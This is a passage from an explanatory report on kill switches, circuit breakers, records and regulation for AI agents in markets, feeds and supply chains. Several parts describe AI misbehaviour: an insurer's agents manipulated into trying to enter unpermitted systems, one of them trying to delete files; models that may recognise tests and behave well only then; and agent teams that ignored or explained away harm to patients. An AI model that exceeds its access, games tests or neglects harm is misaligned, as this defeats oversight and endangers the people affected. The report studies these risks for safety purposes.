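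Somebody usually has to decide to use the switch, and that decision can take longer than the cancellation itself. If Citi's program sold at an even pace, it sold about $93 million of shares a minute, so cancelling it after three minutes would have limited the sale to about $280 million.

A kill switch can also protect the firm that uses it while harming the market. Many trading programs offer to buy as well as sell, so switching them off removes buyers, as happened in the Flash Crash, and raises *k* in the feedback formula. If twenty firms each switch off their programs at the best moment for themselves, together they could make a crash worse.

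### Pausing a single share

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, a system called "limit up-limit down". The bands sit a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside them. If the price gets stuck at the edge of a band, trading in that share pauses for five minutes, and then the exchange that lists the share tries to restart trading.

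The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. Trading paused 1,278 times that day, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% of the pauses involved exchange-traded products. These products are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

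Exchange-traded funds are sensitive to trading pauses in the securities they hold. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If some of the holdings have stopped trading, traders can't be sure what the fund is worth, and they hold back. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds came from a surge in trading just as those who usually offer to buy and sell pulled back. In the opening minutes of trading that day, the amount on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products, according to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

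The exchanges also had different rules for restarting trading after a pause. NYSE Arca limited how far the price could move at reopening. This prevented wild reopening prices, but it also slowed the recovery of funds that had fallen too far and left many orders unfilled. Some securities paused again within a minute of reopening. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a paper from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued that the pauses themselves had worked and that the uncoordinated restarts had added to the confusion. ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but the SEC did later change how trading restarts.

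Other exchanges could once resume trading a paused share after ten minutes, even if the share's main exchange had not set a new price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, January 2017) made them wait for the main exchange unless that exchange had a technical fault, and banned any restart without new price bands. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeated pauses in the same share.

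### Pausing the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all American shares and share options. It depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The first two steps do not apply after 3:25 pm. Exchanges adopted the original version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and it stopped trading only once before 2020.

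#### The halt that did not happen

One morning in August 2015, SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell by as much as 7.8%, but the circuit breaker did not halt trading because its rule uses the index itself, which showed a fall of only 5.2%. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and until they did, the index used their closing prices from Friday. If half of an index by value has fallen 8% and the other half is still counted at old prices, the index shows a fall of only 4%.

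#### March 2020

The circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date in March 2020 | Start of the 15-minute halt | S&P 500's fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12th | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16th | 9:30 am, one second after opening | 12% |
| 18th | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

The exchanges studied these halts with advisers from large trading firms. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The main weakness was that CME, the futures exchange, had to halt its share-index contracts manually. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded.

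That is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that it helps. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Halts are meant to prevent panic rather than hold prices up, so this doesn't mean they failed. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But they are usually most volatile just after the market opens, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so trading would probably have become calmer anyway.

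#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A circuit breaker may also cause some of the selling it is meant to stop. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without one. The argument runs as follows:

1. During a halt, investors cannot sell, whatever news arrives.
2. Holding shares is therefore riskier when a halt is likely, so some investors want to sell first.
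3. Prices have to fall further to attract buyers who will accept that risk.
4. The fall brings the halt closer, which gives other investors a reason to sell.

Economists call this the magnet effect. In the feedback formula, a circuit breaker raises *k* as the market approaches the threshold, then cuts it to zero while trading is halted. In the model, a halt can help on balance if people are mostly speculating irrationally, but hurt if they need to trade to reduce their risks.

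Chen and colleagues compared the model with trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. However, a market gets close to the threshold only after a large fall, when people have other reasons to be nervous. The World Federation of Exchanges studied individual shares around the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them rather than rush to trade. The federation represents the companies that run the halts, and four halts are a small sample. The American evidence for a magnet effect is therefore mixed.

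China's experience fits the theory better. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Trading ended early on 4 January, the first day, and again on 7 January, when prices reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell immediately. The authorities abandoned the rule after the second early close. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

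The Chinese thresholds were also too tight for a market whose prices normally move a lot, according to Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Chen would look for direct signs that a market had stopped working instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thought the American market would probably have been fine without the halts.

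### A circuit breaker for faulty AI?

Existing circuit breakers react to falling prices, whatever the cause. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England suggested that simulations such as Project Logos could explore whether markets also need guardrails against faulty AI (Breeden, 2026). These would work like circuit breakers or kill switches, limiting or stopping trading across the market if AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden was only proposing research, but Seers reported the speech as a possible change of direction, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

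Breeden said those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. An agent that makes one trade a second would need 23,400 approvals in an American trading day. Citi's mistake suggests that approval may not help much even at a slower pace, since a person approved that order. Reading all 711 alerts at ten seconds each would have taken about two hours.

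People can instead set an agent's limits and goals in advance. Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy aims into agents' goals. For example, a firm could instruct a market-making agent to keep offering to buy at least a small amount when prices fall. But the firm would bear the losses while the whole market benefited, so few firms would do this unless a regulator required it or paid for it.

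A market-wide switch for AI would have to identify the faulty agents. The EU's rules make each firm keep track of which program sent an order, but the kill-switch rule does not ask which company's model that program runs on. Even with this information, switching off a faulty model could backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programs sell 6,000 contracts after a 1% fall, and that it takes sales of 10,000 to lower the price by 1%, so *k* is 0.6. The effect of switching off one model depends on how much of the selling and buying it does:

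| Model's share of the programs' sales | Model's share of offers to buy | Sales after switching it off | Sales needed to lower the price by 1% | New *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | One fifth | 3,000 | 8,000 | 0.38 |
| One sixth | One half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 |

The switch calms the market in the first case, but in the second it prevents a fall from ending by itself. Pausing trading for everyone avoids this problem because it stops both buyers and sellers, but it also stops traders whose software is working properly.

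### Slowing down a feed

Companies that run feeds can change them quickly without switching them off. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared temporary "break the glass" measures, such as slowing the growth of political groups (NPR, 2021). After the vote, it also changed its ranking to reduce false claims of electoral fraud (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*).

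The difficulty was deciding when to use the measures and for how long. Facebook reversed as many as 22 of them at some point after the election, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 6 January 2021, rioters broke into the US Capitol shortly after 2 pm, and managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day. Facebook used its strongest tools only after the violence had begun, according to Fortune (2021). Nobody can say whether using them sooner would have made a difference, since people also organised elsewhere.

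Stock exchanges agree in advance to halt trading after a 7% fall, but companies have no comparable threshold for deciding that a feed has become dangerous. Managers have to make a political judgement, and they could suppress legitimate speech if they act too readily. Checking posts one at a time, like checking orders one at a time, can also miss wider harm. An internal Facebook analysis concluded that the company had missed the harm in the wider network because it initially focused on individual violations.

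Facebook's emergency measures adjusted the ranking but did not replace it. A company could go further and show the newest posts first, as Guess and colleagues did in the 2020 experiments. Their results suggest that this simpler feed is a workable fallback but not necessarily a safer one, since it showed users more untrustworthy content. The company would also lose advertising income while people used the site less.

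### Stopping deliveries of food and medicine

A share can go untraded for 15 minutes without much harm, but a hospital can't wait long for insulin. UNFI in effect used a kill switch when it shut down its own systems in 2025, and gaps soon appeared on shelves. The American company Change Healthcare did the same in February 2024 after a cyberattack. Pharmacies used its systems to check patients' insurance, and for about two weeks some patients had to pay the full price of their medicine or go without. Disconnecting was probably the right decision in both cases, but it was disruptive because nothing else was ready to take over.

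Breeden raised the same issue for banks. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022, and whether the most important firms need a completely separate backup system. Food wholesalers could make similar arrangements, but they would also need spare lorries and warehouse space, which cost much more to keep idle than software does.

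A cheaper safeguard is to decide what an ordering system does when someone switches it off. In Amar's first simulations, a model that failed to answer ended up ordering nothing. A shop that sells 100 cases of water a day and has 200 in stock would run out in two days if its orders stopped. If the system instead repeated a normal day's order of 100, the stock would last indefinitely if sales stayed steady, and ten days if they rose to 120 a day. Repeating old orders works less well as demand changes, but it gives staff time to take over. The supplier must still be able to receive orders, so this safeguard would not have helped UNFI's customers.

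Limits on order size can prevent some errors without shutting down the system. A rule that no order may exceed twice the usual amount would have kept the supermarket's system from tripling its order after the storm. The rule would still allow a thousand shops to each order 50% more on the same morning, and it could block the extra order that a town needs in an emergency.

| Control | Speed | What it catches | What it misses | What stopping costs |
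|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Instant | Orders of the wrong size or price, and duplicates | Many reasonable orders that do harm together | Little, unless the limit blocks a genuine order |
| One firm's kill switch | Instant once someone uses it; Citi's trader took 15 minutes to notice the error | A faulty program's unexecuted orders | Completed trades, and faults nobody has noticed | The market loses that firm's offers to buy |
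| Price bands on one share | Seconds, then a five-minute pause | Sudden jumps in a single price | Slower falls across the whole market | Related funds become hard to value, as in August 2015 |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Seconds for shares; about a minute for futures in March 2020 | Very large falls in the index | Smaller crashes, and falls hidden by old prices | Nobody can sell, and some may rush to do so beforehand |
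| Switch for faulty AI models | Unknown; so far only an idea | One faulty model used by many firms | Faults that regulators cannot trace to a model | Could remove more buyers than sellers |
| Emergency changes to a feed | Hours or longer, because managers must decide | Rapid spread of harmful posts | Harm that builds up gradually | Lost activity, and possibly suppressed speech |
| Switching off ordering software | Instant, but recovery can take weeks | Runaway orders and intruders | Panic orders from other firms | Shortages within days unless a fallback is ready |

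## Who can inspect these systems and answer for them?

A kill switch can halt a faulty program, but afterwards someone has to work out what went wrong and who should pay. That requires records, the power to demand them, and a person or company that answers for the result. This oversight is strongest in finance. The EU has wide powers over the largest social networks but uses them slowly. The software that orders food and medicine gets very little outside inspection. Most of these powers apply to one company at a time.

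### Whose agent is it?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case.

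Another proposal is an agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. A model's name isn't enough to identify an agent, because thousands of people may use the same model with different instructions and tools. Suppose an agent splits a job among ten sub-agents, each of which deals with a different bank. Each bank's login records cover only the sub-agent that visited it. An ID that linked the sub-agents to the original agent would show that all ten were working for the same customer.

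Some of the technology already exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which helps companies manage their agents' identities and access, and A2A, a standard protocol that agents use to communicate and divide up tasks. But Chan and colleagues point out that an ID is useful only if others recognise it. A bank can use a private numbering scheme to find its own faulty agent, but a regulator can't use that scheme to check whether the same customer's agents were active at nine other banks.

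An ID could also carry certificates showing, for example, which tools an agent can use or how much it may do without approval. Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. IDs also reduce privacy, and criminals could use a leaked log to find out which agents are worth attacking.

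### What can records prove?

American regulators needed almost five months to explain the 2010 Flash Crash, partly because no single record covered all the exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one. The database, called the consolidated audit trail, tracks each order for US shares and share options from creation to cancellation or sale. It does not cover futures, the market where the crash began.

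It also records what a program did, but not why. To investigate a language-model agent, a regulator would want its instructions, the documents it read, the tools it used and the model version it ran on. The agent's written reasoning would help too, although it may not match what drove the decision.

Someone has to review what the agents do. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who checks 500 actions at random has only about a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 30,000. Automated monitoring can cover more actions, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent if it runs on a similar model.

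For agents that move money, the most important record is the customer's permission. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the British regulator has explained to consumers two ways of giving permission: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within preset limits. In the second case, the bank needs to know the limits and whether the customer has since changed them. The American banks that found agents in customers' accounts could not even verify that the customers had agreed.

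Good records of consent would settle many disputes between a bank and a customer, but they would not prevent a bank run. If a million customers each let an agent move up to £5,000, the agents could withdraw £5 billion in an hour with every transfer authorised.

### What do financial regulators expect?

The Financial Stability Board published 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, first as a draft in June 2026 and then in a final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the rest apply to individual uses of AI:

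1. **Strategy:** the board keeps the use of AI in line with the firm's aims and the risk it is willing to take.
2. **Accountability:** the firm decides who is responsible for what.
3. **Risk management:** the firm adds AI to its existing risk controls and keeps a record of where it uses AI.
4. **Adaptability:** the firm updates its skills and rules as the technology changes.
5. **Risk assessment:** staff assess each use before launch and afterwards.
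6. **Selection:** the firm chooses technology that suits the task and its risks.
7. **Data:** the firm keeps its data accurate, complete and secure.
8. **Explainability:** staff understand how a system reaches its results, and add controls where they can't.
9. **Performance:** staff test the system and keep monitoring it.
10. **Human oversight:** supervision matches the system's risk and autonomy.
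11. **Cyber security:** the firm prepares for attacks on and by AI, and shares information about them.
12. **Suppliers:** the firm manages its dependence on outside providers, including what happens if one fails.

The FSB calls these practices a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard. It has no power to inspect or fine a bank, so the practices matter only if firms choose to follow them or national regulators turn them into rules. In the June draft, the FSB also suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). A firm that took this literally might give each agent a job description, access only to the systems it needs and a named manager. But the comparison doesn't account for speed. The FSB warned that agents' risks can materialise very quickly and that people may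 find it difficult or impossible to undo what an agent has done.

Testing like this can find faults. In one case study in the final report, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can do much more than the FSB because it decides who may offer financial services and can punish firms that break its rules. Its guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers banks, technology companies and social networks. A bank stays responsible for an agent even if it bought the agent from somebody else. According to Albu, the regulator expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

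Firms must also prepare for customers' agents. They need a way to tell whether they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if it makes a mistake. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all.

A technology company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent arranges loans, handles payments or gives financial advice, even if the company says it only supplies software. An app that explains mortgages could trigger this requirement when an update lets it apply for them. These expectations mostly apply existing law to agents, and no public case has yet tested them.

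#### Can a manager answer for an agent?

Under Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, named executives are personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. If something goes wrong in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA said in December 2025 that it would apply the regime to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

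Regulators have already used the regime after a software failure. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank did not return to normal until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready. The bank paid £48.65 million. The case shows that an executive can't pass the blame to a supplier, which matters because so many firms buy their AI from one.

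Reasonable steps are harder to define for an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully specify in advance. A manager who tested the agent, limited its spending and monitored it might have done everything reasonable, in which case nobody would be personally to blame for the loss. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA for practical guidance, including on accountability, by the end of the year, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The FCA has since issued its expectations for agents and examples of good and poor practice.

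#### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, found in July 2026 that the existing framework was sound and that no firm wanted to change the senior managers regime. The review places AI on a scale according to what people still do. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. In the middle, people work alongside it, take its advice or approve what it has prepared. At the other end, AI acts continuously while a person watches the results. As firms move toward that end, it becomes harder to trace who is accountable.

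Mills thought the biggest change for the regulator was at the level of the whole system. The review makes seven recommendations:

- adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates;
- coordinate oversight across the system;
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules;
- expand the FCA's AI Lab, where firms test new products;
- lay the foundations for agents that handle money;
- give supervisors their own AI tools;
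- develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their finances.

Mills's sixth recommendation addresses systemic risk most directly. Supervisors would use AI to look for patterns across firms that no single firm could detect, such as many agents moving money for the same reason. The FCA's board and executives still have to decide whether to adopt the recommendation.

### Who inspects the suppliers?

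A bank can ask its cloud company for documents, but has little power to inspect it. Britain and the EU have therefore given financial regulators direct powers over the most important suppliers. The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

| | Britain's critical third party regime | EU's DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets |
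| Who is on the list | British or European arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | 19 companies on the first list, in November 2025, including the same four, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg |
| What overseers can see | Self-assessments, incident reports, test results and, if needed, an outside expert's review | Documents, records and premises, including through on-site inspections |
| What they can do | Give directions, criticise a supplier publicly, and restrict or ban its services to financial firms | Make recommendations, and charge up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day a supplier refuses to cooperate, for up to six months |

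Under DORA, national regulators can also, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a supplier. There is no public case of either regime forcing a supplier out, and it would be hard to do. Banning a cloud company that ran half of a country's payment systems could cause the disruption regulators wanted to prevent, so inspections and public criticism are more realistic.

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft both sell models. Even for those two, the rules mainly concern whether a service is secure and keeps running, so a model could pass every such test while misjudging the same stock for fifty funds.

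DORA also requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors. The EU authorities combined the registers to decide which suppliers were critical. This is one of the few cases in which regulators have compiled information on how firms across a sector depend on their suppliers, which no single firm could have done.

### Who inspects the feeds?

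The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on social networks and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess whether their services, including their ranking software, create systemic risks, for example to elections or public health. They must reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their work. The European Commission can demand data, ask how an algorithm works, inspect offices, and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

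Since October 2025, researchers studying systemic risks have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. In principle, they could ask how many people saw posts that fact-checkers had rated false, which an outsider would have needed to know to detect Facebook's ranking fault. But researchers must know what to ask for, and approval takes time. An annual audit could also miss a fault that comes and goes over a few months.

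The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million after a case that had taken almost two years. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users, that its public database of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these findings concerned how X ranks posts.

The Commission has since turned to how platforms rank content. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to cover the company's recommendation software, and in February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommendations, was addictive. Such cases are harder to prove than one about a missing database, because the Commission has to show that a ranking creates a risk and that the company did too little about it. The evidence on how feeds affect opinions is mixed, which will give companies plenty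 of room to dispute the Commission's claims.

The Act may also reach AI assistants. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The Commission then began to examine whether the feature counts as a very large search engine. If it does, OpenAI will have to assess risks such as everyone receiving the same mistaken summary.

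### Who inspects ordering software?

Nobody routinely inspects the software that orders goods. A fund's trading program must follow rules on limits, records and kill switches, but a supermarket can let a program order milk for a thousand shops without telling any regulator. Authorities mainly monitor the results. American drug makers, for instance, must warn the Food and Drug Administration if they expect to interrupt supplies of certain important medicines, whether the cause is a factory fire or a bad forecast.

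Cyber security is an exception. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had until October 2024 to put into national law, covers transport operators, food wholesalers and large food producers, among others. These organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems and give an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident. An attack like the one on UNFI would qualify. An order for three times too much water from a system that had not been attacked probably would not, because the directive concerns the security of systems rather than the quality of their decisions.

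The EU's AI Act does concern decisions, but it leaves out most supply chains. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that controls water pressure could be covered, for example. The list does not include ports, food warehouses, medicine wholesalers or share trading.

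Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the duties, including those for critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027.

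A different part of the Act already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Commission can therefore inspect a model that twenty supermarket chains use, although nobody inspects how the chains use it.

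### Rehearsing a failure

A stress test estimates what would happen in a crisis. Most tests examine one bank at a time and take the market's behaviour as given. In 2023 the Bank of England started one that included the market's reactions. The Bank gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same imaginary ten-day shock and asked each what it would do. It then worked out how their combined actions would move prices and shared the results with the firms so they could revise their answers.

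The second round is important because it captures feedback. If ten funds each plan to sell £100 million of bonds at today's price, none has allowed for the other nine selling too. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, which a regulator who checked only the funds or only the banks would have missed.

That exercise took about 17 months and relied on what managers said they would do. Testers could examine AI agents' decisions directly by giving copies of many firms' agents the same false headline and letting them trade in a simulated market. Project Logos will do something similar with agents that researchers build. Testing firms' actual agents would be more informative, but the firms would have to hand over copies of valuable software, and an update could make the results outdated within weeks.

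#### When a model suspects a test

A more basic weakness of such tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Testers have seen recent models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

A model that identifies a situation as a possible test doesn't necessarily behave differently. But suppose, as a worst case with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations and never when it identifies a possible test. If it identifies 96% of tests this way, testers will observe misbehaviour in only 4% × 5% = 0.2% of cases. In 1,000 trials they would find two failures instead of 50. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution only then, although engineers had designed that software to cheat.

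The problem is less serious for some tests. A model has no obvious reason to hide a tendency to order too much stock, and it can't hide a failure caused by lack of skill. But for agents with access to money or important systems, supervisors would need to compare test results with logs from real use.

#### Drills for people

People need practice too, especially if automation has taken away their routine work. Since March 2025, the main British financial firms have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within set limits, even in severe but plausible scenarios. North American electricity companies rehearse their response to attacks on the grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx.

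A food wholesaler could switch off its ordering software for one planned day and measure how much staff can deliver by hand. This would give the company a figure it otherwise lacks for how long shops' stocks would last in a real outage. The figure would be optimistic if the drill took place on a quiet day, since staff would know that the software would be back the next day and customers would not be panicking.

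### Can agents supervise one another?

Companies could ask AI agents to check each other's work, which would be much faster than human inspection. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this and other arrangements on five Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

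In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The teams usually caught fewer cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 it was about one point lower.

The main reason was diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent looked after its own part, so the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When agents did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. An agent that sticks to its assigned job follows its instructions, but a team of such agents can leave nobody responsible for the result.

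The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of the improvement remains after allowing for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Left after allowing for those three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
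| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. It helped because an agent now tested the program and fixed what was wrong. The safety document, in which the manager agent wrote down the safety requirements, barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it apparently made them more cautious in their work on their own parts.

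Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coding agents that reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these consistently closed the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The improvement from the group chat could have been due to chance.

In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, many of which were popular but false. Teams again did worse on safety than a single agent, though Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at three points. Adding both a safety lead and document brought most models close to the single agent's result. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than in the first task. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiments can't show whether reviewers from another company would catch more.

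A higher safety score also had drawbacks. A program that treats every patient for sepsis catches every case, but it is expensive and gives many people treatment they don't need. The experiments show how to make a team as careful as a single agent, but somebody still has to decide how careful it should be.

### Who watches the space between firms?

A safety lead for one program can test all of it and change any part, but nobody has that authority over the agents of fifty competing firms. Central banks come closest to having it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a duty to look for threats to the whole financial system and can make recommendations to anyone, but it has no regular record of which models firms' agents use, what instructions the agents have or how they would react to the same news. No institution has a comparable duty for supply chains.

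Even good supervision of each firm can miss a risk that arises when many firms act at once. Suppose 30 banks use the same cloud company and plan to move to the same backup if it fails, and each would need 5% of the backup's spare capacity. An inspector could visit every bank and correctly conclude that its plan would work on its own. But if all 30 moved at once, they would need 150% of the spare capacity, and at least ten would be left without a working backup.

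A regulator could find this problem by adding up 30 numbers if every bank had to report the same measure. The DORA registers show that such reporting is feasible for contracts. Firms could also report which model each important agent runs on and the largest amount it can trade, pay or order without approval. Reporting to the regulator rather than to each other would avoid the legal trouble competitors can face when they share confidential data.

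Reports of this kind would show where many firms depend on the same thing, but not how their agents would react to each other. To see that, regulators would have to watch agents in use. Chan and colleagues suggest "agent channels", which would keep agents' dealings with a bank or shop separate from those of human customers. Regulators could then measure how much agents were doing and notice if thousands of them suddenly did the same thing. The channels would work only if most agents used them, and an agent that can operate an ordinary website has little need to unless the channel is faster or the website blocks it.
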